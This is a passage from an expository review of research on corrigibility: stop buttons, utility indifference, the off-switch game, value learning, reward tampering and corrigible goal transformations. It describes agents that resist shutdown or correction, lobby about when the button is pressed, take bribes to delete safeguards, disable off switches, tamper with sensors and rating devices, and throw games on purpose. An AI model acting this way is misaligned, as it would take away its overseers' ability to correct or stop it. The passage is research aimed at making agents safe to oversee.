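The agent loses 50 if its stored R_S is damaged, but nothing if the electric line breaks. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a press at the end of this step and none later. Damage to R_S then carries an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.5, so the agent would give up two petrol cars, worth 4 in total, to prevent it, but would not give up any to save the electric line.

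The agent resists only changes that would affect its behaviour. In one simulation, it could change the reward for a petrol car after the press, which was initially −2. It was indifferent to changing the reward to 0.5, because an agent with that reward function would still build electric cars. It refused to change the reward to 1, which would have made the two kinds of car equally good.

Holtman argues that the 2015 agent failed to preserve its shutdown behaviour partly because its utility function was outside the world state, where it could not change, so the agent had no reason to protect it. This explanation is fair for changes to the agent itself. But moving the function into the state would not be enough, because the 2015 correction would compensate the agent for a damaged R_S just as it does for other losses after a press. The move does help, because the correction can then specify which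 function the hypothetical agent stores. The move does not help with Soares and colleagues' other example, heavy machinery built without a way to stop it, because that machinery is part of x, like the electric line.

### The proof and its conditions

Holtman's proof concerns a version of the agent that breaks ties in favour of leaving its stored function exactly as it is. It has three conditions:

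- **C1:** In every world state, an agent storing R, R_N or R_S chooses an action that is certain to leave the stored function unchanged.
- **C2:** Each reward function gives the same score to the same events, whichever of the three functions the agent stores.
- **C3:** The rest of the world behaves the same way, whichever of the three functions the agent stores.

The proof works backwards in time. After the press, R gives the same scores as R_S. By C2 and C3, replacing R with R_S throughout the agent's calculation changes none of the numbers, so the agent acts exactly like one that stores only R_S.

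In the first step after the press, R also includes the correction. The correction adds the same amount to the value of every available action, so it doesn't change which is best. The value of the agent's real future under R_S cancels the second term of the correction, leaving V(R_N, R_N x), the value of carrying on as if nobody had pressed the button.

To find what the agent does before the press, one can write out all its possible futures and stop each at the moment of a press. The value at each stopping point is V(R_N, R_N x), the same as for an agent that stores only R_N. Every other term also matches, so both agents choose the same action.

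This establishes two of the five desiderata: the agent obeys the button and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Holtman says that the agent meets all five, but the argument for the other three is less formal. It depends on designing the button so that interfering with it takes resources, on R_N containing no separate reason to touch it, and on an expectation about subagents.

C1 is the most demanding condition because it assumes that the agent succeeds in keeping its function. It even rules out the example in which the agent gives up two petrol cars to protect R_S. An agent that stores only R_N has no R_S to protect and would not give up the cars, so the two agents would act differently and the proof's conclusion would be false. Holtman thinks some version of C1 is unavoidable.

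### A detector that never goes off

Holtman could not complete the proof without C3, so the next step was to look for an agent that could benefit from breaking it. Suppose the agent builds a detector that reads its stored function and halves electric production if that function is R_S. The detector never goes off in reality, because the real agent stores R, which contains R_S as only one of its parts. But it goes off in the hypothetical future that the correction uses, where the agent stores R_S alone.

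In the endless example, the second term of the correction would fall from 100 to 50, raising the correction to 150. The real factory would still earn 100 after the press, so the agent's total would be 250 instead of 200. In the simulations, an agent that could build such a device built one and then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the gain sooner. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage".

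One remedy is to shield the agent's computer and surround it with noise, so that no detector can read the stored function. This may not stop an agent with a flawed model of physics, because the agent only needs to expect the detector to work. Holtman's better remedy changes the hypothetical futures. The agent in those futures still stores R, as the real agent does, but a rule outside the world makes it act on R_S or R_N instead. A detector would then find the same function in every case. The remedy works by moving part of the function back outside the world, and the proof for this improved correction needs only a version of C1.

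### The Weasel and the Cat

To test C1, Holtman imagined worlds in which something attacks the stored function. In one, an Unstoppable Weasel gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring, which completely scrambles the function. The agent can't stop it, so no design could make an agent corrigible in this world.

A second creature, the Bribal Cat, appears just before step 3 and offers the agent some petrol cars if it will delete its correction. The agent refused four cars and accepted six, then became an uncorrected agent and lobbied to delay the press. A small bribe is enough because the original function does not depend on the timing of the press, so the later lobbying lowers its value by only one car per lobbying action.

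The bribe can also affect the agent's behaviour before the Cat arrives. In some simulations, the agent foresaw that it would accept the bribe and lobbied for an earlier press while it still had its correction, which would leave its successor less time to waste cars on lobbying.

Designers can make the agent require more cars before it accepts a change to the stored function by subtracting 10,000 whenever that function changes. With this penalty, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. Each car is worth 2, so the first 5,000 only cancel the penalty, and the number required beyond that is about the same as before.

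A large penalty might lead the agent to put a lot of its resources into guarding against unlikely accidents, such as a meteorite strike. It would also make the agent easier to blackmail. If someone demands two petrol cars, worth 4, and threatens to change the function otherwise, the penalty alone is reason enough to comply whenever the threat has more than a 0.04% chance of being real.

Holtman concludes that one can prove corrigibility only by limiting what the universe may contain. It remains open how an agent should behave when it expects an attack to succeed, and whether a clever attacker could exploit the agent's efforts to limit the damage.

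### Neglected equipment and unstoppable subagents

The corrected agent's indifference to a broken electric line also showed up in the simulations. In one, a physical process would permanently disable electric production at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car at step 3 to stop it. The uncorrected agent gave up the car, but the corrected agent didn't and had nothing useful to do after step 10.

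Holtman's repair subtracts 10,000 in any state where an agent storing R_S could expect a value below 5. With this penalty, the agent prevents the breakdown. The penalty also applies in the hypothetical future where the agent carries on with R_N, so pressing the button earlier or later would not avoid it, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to lobby.

The same repair works for some subagents. In another simulation, the agent could build a second petrol line run by a subagent, with or without a way to stop it, at the same cost. Without the repair, the corrected agent was indifferent between the two. After a press, an unstoppable line would make ten petrol cars per step, scoring −20, while the agent's own electric cars would score 10. With the repair, this triggers the penalty, so the agent builds the line it can stop.

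Holtman also tried multiplying the correction by 0.9, so that the agent would give some weight to what happens after the button press. The agent then built the stoppable line but also lobbied a little.

Neither method works for a subagent that makes only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so an unstoppable engine factory does not lower the agent's reward after the press. Designers could penalise all unstoppable subagents, but they would have to define "subagent" and "stopped" without loopholes. Holtman gives the example of a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for fun with a subsidy from the agent. The agent could end the subsidy after a press, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club, or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

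For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that capable agents will want to keep control of their subagents, because they can't be sure which tasks they will need done later. This is plausible for ordinary surprises, such as a shortage of parts, but less convincing for a button press, because the corrected agent plans as if its normal function will always apply.

### Replacing the button with an input terminal

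The car factory's designers have to write R_S before they start the agent. Holtman (2020) removes this requirement in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* by giving people a terminal through which they can load a new function at any time. The agent has a fixed "container" reward function, which applies whatever "payload" function people loaded last. The world state consists of the terminal's current signal, its previous signal, and everything else.

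When the two signals differ, the container function adds the same kind of correction, with the old payload function in place of R_N and the new one in place of R_S. If people replace a function worth 200 with one worth 100, the agent gets 100 in compensation. If they later change it back, the agent loses 100. The agent therefore gains nothing by persuading people to load a function worth more.

Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its current payload function will never change, and compares this to bureaucracy. Civil servants may know that a subsidy for solar panels is failing and will soon end, but they keep approving applications until the policy changes. Holtman also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls future signals from the terminal. This second result requires an isolation condition, meaning that a change in the signal can affect the rest of the world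 only through the agent's actions.

Even with both properties, the agent can have a reason to lobby. In a second factory world, people attack the petrol line if the agent keeps making petrol cars for three steps after they tell it to stop. The real agent obeys, so the attack never happens. But the agent plans as if it will make petrol cars forever, and an agent that really did that would want to delay the order that leads to the attack. In the simulations, the agent lobbied in reality when its lobbying power was between 0.4 and 0.8. With a power of 1 or more, it did no lobbying in reality because, in the future it imagined, it could do all its lobbying after the order.

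The terminal also makes maintenance more complicated, because people might later use it to have the factory make something else, such as paperclips. Holtman suggests penalising the agent for losing the ability to serve any of a broad set of possible payload functions. These penalties would be part of the payload function, so people could adjust them through the terminal.

In this model, the payload function is part of the world state, but the container function is outside it. The agent therefore cannot lose its container function the way the 2019 agent can lose R. Holtman refers back to the 2019 paper for the argument that an agent would protect its container function.

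### Planning in a world without updates

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) reproduces the terminal agent's behaviour without using a correction. Its design uses two models. The "learning world" describes the real agent, its surroundings and the observations it learns from. The agent builds the "planning world" to choose its next action, and designers can deliberately make this model inaccurate. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and takes it in reality.

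For a stop button, designers leave the stopping mechanism out of the planning world. People can still press the button there, but the imagined agent keeps working, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent a press, even though a press stops it in the real world.

In the terminal example, an agent can either make ten paperclips now or use this step to load a function that returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in every later step. If its planning world scores each step by the signal at that step, the agent will load the new function. Holtman warns that such an agent would fight people for control of the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning. The safer planning world scores every step by the agent's current signal, and the imagined agent never reads later signals. The agent would then give up ten paperclips and gain nothing by loading the new function.

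The safer agent scores every step by its current function and ignores how an update would change its later actions. It needs the second property because a realistic agent also scores every step by its current function, yet still resists updates. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the safer agent is an ignorant agent, but only about the terminal signal. They considered such indifference a risk, but this design aims for indifference to updates. The physical terminal is still part of the planning world, so the agent may take it apart for scrap metal, as Armstrong warned about the button. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of scrap closer by.

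The agent can also have indirect reasons to interfere. It might plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips, and its threats would work better if it blocked the stop button first. Leaving the stopping mechanism out of the planning world does not remove this reason, because it comes from how the people in that world would respond.

The 2019 model assumed that the factory's sensors work. In 2021, Holtman considered an agent that could feed false paperclip counts to its own computer and damage its safety mechanisms in the process. One precaution is to cap the reward per step, for instance at 5,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, no plan could then be worth more than 50,000. Designers could also surround the computer with burglar alarms and set a penalty of 200 times that maximum for triggering one. Even if the agent had a 99% chance of getting past the alarms, its expected penalty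 would be 0.01 × 200 × 50,000 = 100,000, twice the most it could gain.

In case the agent finds an easy way to fool the alarms, Holtman adds a decoy button that is less protected and gives a larger reward than any plan could otherwise earn. The agent should go for this button first. Pressing it shuts down the real agent, but the planning world doesn't include the shutdown.

Holtman does not claim that such measures can reduce the risk to zero, because one can always describe an unlikely failure that gets past them. Holtman advises using several independent safeguards. Subagents are still a problem, since one built to serve the planning world's goal would probably have no stop button of its own. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping subagents unsolved, which is more cautious than the 2019 claim to meet all five desiderata.

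### Hudson's objection

Hudson objects that safe interruptibility requires states without the agent or its shutdown signals, and says that Holtman's approach has a similar problem. Hudson cites the 2020 terminal paper, not the 2019 model.

The objection doesn't hold for the 2019 model. Its states include the agent's reward function, the button, and the sensors and motors, and the agent can foresee a press and act on the button. C3 is the condition closest to Hudson's restriction. It allows the function to be in the state but doesn't let the rest of the world respond to which of the three functions is there. The improved correction removes that condition. The model still leaves the rest of the agent's decision-making machinery outside the world, but it includes the reward function, which is the part people want to update.

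The objection fits the terminal paper somewhat better. Its states include the physical terminal and its signals, but the isolation condition limits what the signals can affect. The agent in the 2021 paper plans with a model in which later signals have no effect on its rewards or actions. But this change to the planning world is deliberate, and the learning world still contains the signals.

Hudson's own model also stores the goal in the state. Much like C3, it requires that the agent's goal not affect what happens next, except for whether the goal itself changes. But Hudson needs this condition only to show that making a goal corrigible doesn't reduce performance, not to show that the goal is corrigible.

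## When the channel carries evidence about the right utility function

In Holtman's designs, people use a button or a terminal to replace the agent's goal, and designers have to make the agent indifferent to the replacement. Designers can also build an agent that treats the message as information about a goal it already has. When the office manager tells a cleaning robot of this kind to stop, the robot concludes that continuing would probably serve that goal badly. It therefore has its own reason to keep the channel open, but only as long as it needs the information.

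### An average over candidate goals

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents called value learners. They learn and maximise a utility function that they don't know at first, provided that their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. The agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability after any history h. It scores the history by the weighted average

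U*(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

where the sum runs over the candidates.

Suppose the cleaning robot could vacuum during a meeting. Vacuuming then is worth 10 if people care most about clean floors and −6 if they care most about quiet, and the robot considers the two equally likely. Vacuuming at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. Asking first takes time, which lowers the score by 1, but the robot then vacuums only if people want it to. Asking is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4, so the robot asks.

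The robot sees the benefit of asking because the formula scores each possible history using the probabilities the robot would assign to different goals at the end of that history. Everitt and colleagues warn against the tempting mistake of forming a best guess about the goal now and scoring every simulated future by that guess. A robot programmed this way would see no benefit in asking, because it would score the future as though the answer could never change its beliefs about the goal.

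The robot's opinion about what people want can change, but U* is fixed once the designers write P(U | h), the rule for interpreting evidence. A value learner therefore has the same reason to protect this rule as other agents have to protect their goals. If the rule counts silence as consent and an engineer tries to correct it, the robot judges the correction by the old rule. It may therefore resist the correction, even though it accepts new evidence about what people want.

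### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision by a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person but doesn't know U. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility, which the person can recognise but can't write down as a function.

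Suppose the action is worth +3 or −2 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. If the robot waits, a person who judges accurately allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Because waiting is worth more, the robot leaves its off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same argument proves a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value.

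The robot benefits from waiting because the person's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the robot would do better to act at once.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.5 × 3 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 2 × e = 1.5 − 2.5e.

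This is less than 0.5 when e is above 0.4, so the robot would defer even to a rather careless person. It tolerates far fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is worth +3 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an accurate person | Error rate above which the robot acts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 6.9% |
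| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.7% |

A robot that is certain of U defers only to a person who never errs. This is sometimes the right behaviour, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

In the main model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 1, the person allows the +3 action about 95% of the time and the −2 action about 12% of the time, so waiting is worth about 1.31.

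Designers who make the robot more deferential by giving it more uncertainty than its evidence justifies also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty and found that it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from making it more deferential was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Later papers relaxed the assumptions about the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) modelled a person with limited rationality who sends the robot messages about their preferences. It again found that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's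 utility.

But uncertainty may not be enough. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not learn people's actual preferences. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) partly answers the first point by proving that, under broad conditions, a rational agent expects to benefit from refining its own values if the burden of doing so is reasonable. Designers would still have to build an agent that meets those conditions, and the result does not address Neth's second point.

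### When the robot's starting assumptions are wrong

The guarantee for the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. Ryan Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this defeats the purpose of an off switch, which people need most when something else in the design has failed. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the game.)

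In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot always chooses the risky route, whatever it learns about θ, because it calculates that route's value as 2 or 54, and both are more than 1.

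The disaster happens in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does. An off switch along the risky route doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot understands the instruction but still calculates that carrying on is better.

Carey compares this with a robot hard-coded to shut down when told to. The person can recommend the safe route, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot yields a value of 1 and a faulty one yields 0, so the expected value is 0.9. The hard-coded rule requires only one small piece of code to work, rather than the whole reward function and every prior probability. But a robot that knows about the rule may avoid the place where people can give the order.

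Carey says that a wrong prior can cause the same failure as a sign error. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game believes the action is worth either +3 or +1, when it is really worth −2. The robot is uncertain how much the action is worth, but it has ruled out that the action is harmful, so it interprets any attempt to stop it as a mistake. If it expects even occasional mistakes, it will act without waiting for the human.

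### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Even with correct beliefs, the robot may find a better source of information about U than the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the person's decision being the only evidence about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source instead, and decide for itself.

Suppose the robot can find out U exactly by studying the person, but doing so lowers utility by 0.1. It would then act only if U is +3, so this plan is worth 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. Waiting for the person's decision is worth 1.5 − 2.5e, where e is the person's error rate. If the person errs more than 4% of the time, waiting is worth less than 1.4, and the robot would prefer to disable the switch and study the person.

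Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this a general objection. People might tell an uncertain AI system that it should let them shut it down because they know more than it does about its ideal goal. But the system could do better by learning that goal from them, after which it would have no further reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it has a reason to avoid being shut down before then.

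If the system has learned what people want, its refusal to defer does them no harm by that standard. The danger is that it stops learning when it has the wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. It has a reason to ask people about colours, but no answer would lead it to make something other than paperclips. As in Carey's problem, uncertainty partly protects designers while the system is learning, but that protection disappears if the system becomes confident in a mistake.

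A system that is sure of its goal still has a reason to accept oversight if it doubts its own competence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows the person's utility function might still choose an action the person knows to be disastrous, because it lacks some fact about the world. *The Veto Variable* therefore considers only agents that expect no useful corrections, either to their goals or to their factual beliefs, when it argues that human override lowers an agent's expected utility.

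### Choosing whom to ask

The people in the off-switch game know what they want before the robot asks, and asking doesn't change it. An agent that learns its goal while acting on it may be able to influence which goal it learns. Armstrong called this problem "motivated value selection" in 2015. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives precise conditions for avoiding it.

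In their example, a child chooses between two careers, banker and doctor. The child asks one parent, accepts the answer as final, and then scores its life by the matching reward function. It is easier to do well as a banker, so the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor", it asks its mother. It learns nothing from her answer, because choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing the reward function.

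Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function R a probability after a complete history h. The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine those probabilities and the agent's history only helps it work out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ.

A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable. This means that the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent could end up with is the same whatever policy it follows, so the agent can't push this average towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

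Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what it believes about its parents:

| What the child believes | Type of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Both parents would reveal the same fact |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
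| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child can choose the answer |

An unriggable process can still lead an agent to behave badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it swaps them, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the functions and then loses.

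Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The main equivalence result is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process produces the same expected reward function after every complete history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. Constructing it may require enlarging the set of possible environments or using strange reward functions. In the second row of the table, for example, the equivalent process gives the child 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function when both parents would say "banker".

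The equivalence also applies to the chess agent, so some uninfluenceable process would make an agent lose on purpose in the same way. Designers therefore need to check both that the right facts determine the reward function and that the agent can't influence those facts.

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

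### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write that function itself. The designers can instead specify the function that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by writing its own, because what it writes is no evidence of what that person would have written.

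The researchers tested this on a grid where an agent could collect money or a stethoscope, and could ask its father or mother which of two utility functions was correct. They counted the mother's answer as correct. The banker function gave 10 for the money, the doctor function gave 1 for the stethoscope, and each step lowered the score by 0.1. The father was one square from the start and the mother was two. The standard agent accepted the first answer it received, and if it asked nobody, it gave each function equal weight. The counterfactual agent used the answer its mother would have given if it had gone straight to her. The researchers trained the agents 1,000 times in each set-up.

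| What the agents believed | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Walks to the mother and back before taking the money, for 9.5 | Takes the money at once, for 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money; expects 4.9 but gets −0.1 by the correct function | Takes the stethoscope, for 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer; expects 5.2 but gets 2.45 by the correct function | Asks the mother, for 5.0 |
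| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father, for 5.2 | The same |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows the answer but has to hear it before the banker function applies in full. In the second, it avoids asking because it values the money at 5 under its present mixture of the two functions, and the answer would reduce that to 0. These results confirm the mathematics in a very small world, but they don't show that a more complex learning system would find the same strategies.

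The method also makes agents harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to decide a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard considers a related problem: an agent that learns people's values might change the people to make them easier to satisfy. He proposes that the agent judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. If the cleaning robot had to judge next year's office by its owners' values today, it would gain nothing by teaching them to enjoy dust. But it would also ignore any changes of mind the owners reached on their own.

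### Scoring the future by the current reward function

In a 2019 paper on reward tampering (revised 2021), Everitt and colleagues compare learning about a goal with what they call current-reward-function optimisation, in which people update a stored reward function and the agent scores all future states by the function it has now. They trace this second approach to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

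Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t and Θₜ the reward function in place at that step. At step k, a standard reward-maximising agent maximises the expected total of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

This agent can gain by changing later functions. An agent that uses its current function instead maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

The agent can't change Θₖ, because that function was already in place when the agent chose. As in the 2016 paper, whether the agent resists updates then depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour.

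Everitt and colleagues explain the difference using causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from each decision or event to whatever it can affect. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but a path does not prove one exists.

If the agent plans for later changes to its reward function, there is a path from its present action to its next reward function, then to its next action, the state that follows, and the reward that its current function assigns. This is the realistic agent from the 2016 paper, and the path shows why it may preserve its reward function.

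If the agent plans as though it will follow its current function forever, as the ignorant agent does, that path no longer exists. An update still changes the agent's actual behavior. It may carry rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive an update, and then remove them to make room for diamonds.

Both results need the 2016 paper's condition that the installed function does not directly affect the world or the score. For the agent that plans for later changes, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might change its function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

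An agent that plans for changes to its utility function will protect it from accidents such as a power surge, but may also resist its users' corrections. An agent that ignores future changes will accept corrections but won't protect its function from accidents, so the choice depends on which risk worries the designers more.

### Five agents in the same grid

Everitt and colleagues compare five designs in the earlier grid of rocks and diamonds, with its user tile, its two reward tiles and its mistaken starting reward for rocks:

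| Agent | What it maximises | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward from whichever function is in place at each step | Makes both rocks and diamonds worth +1, then collects both |
| Current function, plans for changes | The current function | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes | The current function | Neither avoids the user nor changes the tiles, and collects diamonds |
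| Direct learning | The function the user intends | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The function that would be in place if it had followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts that the user would have corrected it, and collects diamonds |

The third agent succeeds partly because of the layout. The user stands next to the agent's starting square, on the way to the rocks and diamonds, so the agent gets the correction without looking for it. If the user stood in a distant corner, an agent indifferent to updates would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks.

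The direct learner does have a reason to find the user, because it treats what the user provides as evidence. Under assumptions like those above, its only reason to influence that evidence is to make it more informative. It would therefore not steer the user towards an easier goal, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more.

The direct learner also needs a rule linking the evidence to the user's intentions. It never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this rule from experience, and its designers have to supply it. If they get the rule wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative, as in Carey's example.

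The counterfactual agent doesn't need designers to specify this rule if it can learn how the user makes updates. However, it may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the cleaning robot does something alarming that the safe policy would never have done, the manager might change the robot's reward function in response, and the robot could disregard the change.

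Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. An agent could learn about its goal in an uninfluenceable way but ignore the possibility that people will change the learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them. This reduces the danger of a wrong evidence rule, but people would still have to notice the problem in time.

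### False inputs

None of these methods stops an agent from giving its reward function false observations, like the fake diamonds in the other version of the grid, because doing so doesn't change the function itself.

One remedy is to reward the agent based on its whole history. The function could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, then walks right and stops, which is the intended way to push the diamond into the goal area. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever a fixed policy can reliably complete the task. But if designers have to specify every step, they might as well program the policy directly.

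Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. One world model might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is present as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite of the intended behaviour if applied to the second.

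The question about later changes therefore also arises for the world model. An agent that plans for such changes may resist retraining because its future self would serve a different goal, a reason that doesn't apply to an agent that ignores them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that combining an agent that ignores later changes with rewards based on beliefs can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering. Designers still have to find a reward function that can identify success from the agent's beliefs.

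Sharing one camera between the agent and its reward function gives some natural protection against tampering, because an agent that blocks the camera loses information it needs. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can fool that camera and keep its own view clear.

### Testing the predictions

Everitt and colleagues derived these incentives from diagrams and worked examples. They said the next step was to test practical learning algorithms in settings where tampering is possible, and pointed to REALab, a framework that Ramana Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020 for such experiments. REALab builds on a model in which the reward an agent observes can differ from the true reward.

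In another 2020 project, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues developed a training method called decoupled approval. The agent chooses an action to take and, separately, a possible action for people to rate. Suppose the cleaning robot can either clean or tamper with the rating device, and tampering changes every rating to 10. People would rate cleaning 6 and tampering 0. If they rate whatever the robot has just done, the device records 6 for cleaning and 10 for tampering, so the robot learns to tamper.

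With decoupled ratings, the robot may ask about either action, regardless of which one it is taking. While it tampers, the device rates both actions 10. While it cleans, the device works correctly and rates cleaning 6 and tampering 0. If the robot takes each action half the time, cleaning averages 8 and tampering averages 5, so it learns to clean. The false ratings don't favour tampering because they add the same amount to both averages. The method would fail if the robot could make the device rate tampering 10 and cleaning 0, because tampering would then average 5 and cleaning 3.

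## Objectives designed to accept updates

An indifference correction compensates the agent for an update, and a value learner accepts an update because it carries information. Three recent proposals use other methods. One scores each action as if the agent would refuse updates, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. Another ranks waiting for human approval above doing the task. A third trains the agent to have no preference about when people shut it down.

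### When a goal counts as corrigible

Like Holtman, Hudson stores the agent's goal in the world state. Each state combines a goal, made up of a reward function and a discount factor, with the rest of the environment. The agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, meaning that it foresees how an update would change its behaviour but scores the results by its current goal.

Designers choose which channels can carry authorised updates. A goal is corrigible if the best actions would stay the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive those updates in any chosen set of future states. Suppose the cleaning robot pushes a cupboard in front of its stop button. The robot would leave the cupboard alone if pressing the button could not change its goal, so its goal is not corrigible. A robot would also fail this test if it provoked people into pressing the button because it preferred the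 new goal's results.

However, an agent that is indifferent between accepting and refusing updates passes the test, because it values both options equally with or without the guarantee. So the definition doesn't ensure that an agent will accept an update. Hudson's construction adds a separate reason to accept.

### Direct path or detour

In Hudson's main example, an agent walks across a grid to a target. The direct path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the path disables such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the tile triggers a request half the time. The direct path takes 6 steps, the route via the button takes 10, and an agent that shuts down earns nothing.

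An agent that takes the direct path expects 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90 if it refuses any request, and half as much, 2.95, if it accepts requests. The detour is worth 0.9⁹ × 10 = 3.87 either way, because no request can arrive on it.

Simple fixes don't work here. If designers forbid refusals, the agent takes the detour, since 3.87 is more than 2.95. If they give it a large reward for shutting down on request, it may keep stepping back onto the tile until a request arrives.

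Hudson first lets the agent refuse authorised updates without penalty. The button then gives the agent no advantage over refusing, and using it takes four extra steps. Under the original goal, the agent now does best to take the direct path but refuse the update.

The next step replaces the original goal with a one-step goal. The reward for choosing an action a in state s is

Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts updates, or Q(s, a with refusal) if it refuses them.

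Here Q is the expected discounted total, by the original goal, of taking the action while refusing updates and then continuing to pursue the original goal. The bonus δ can be any positive number. With δ = 1, the four options score as follows:

| Path and response | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
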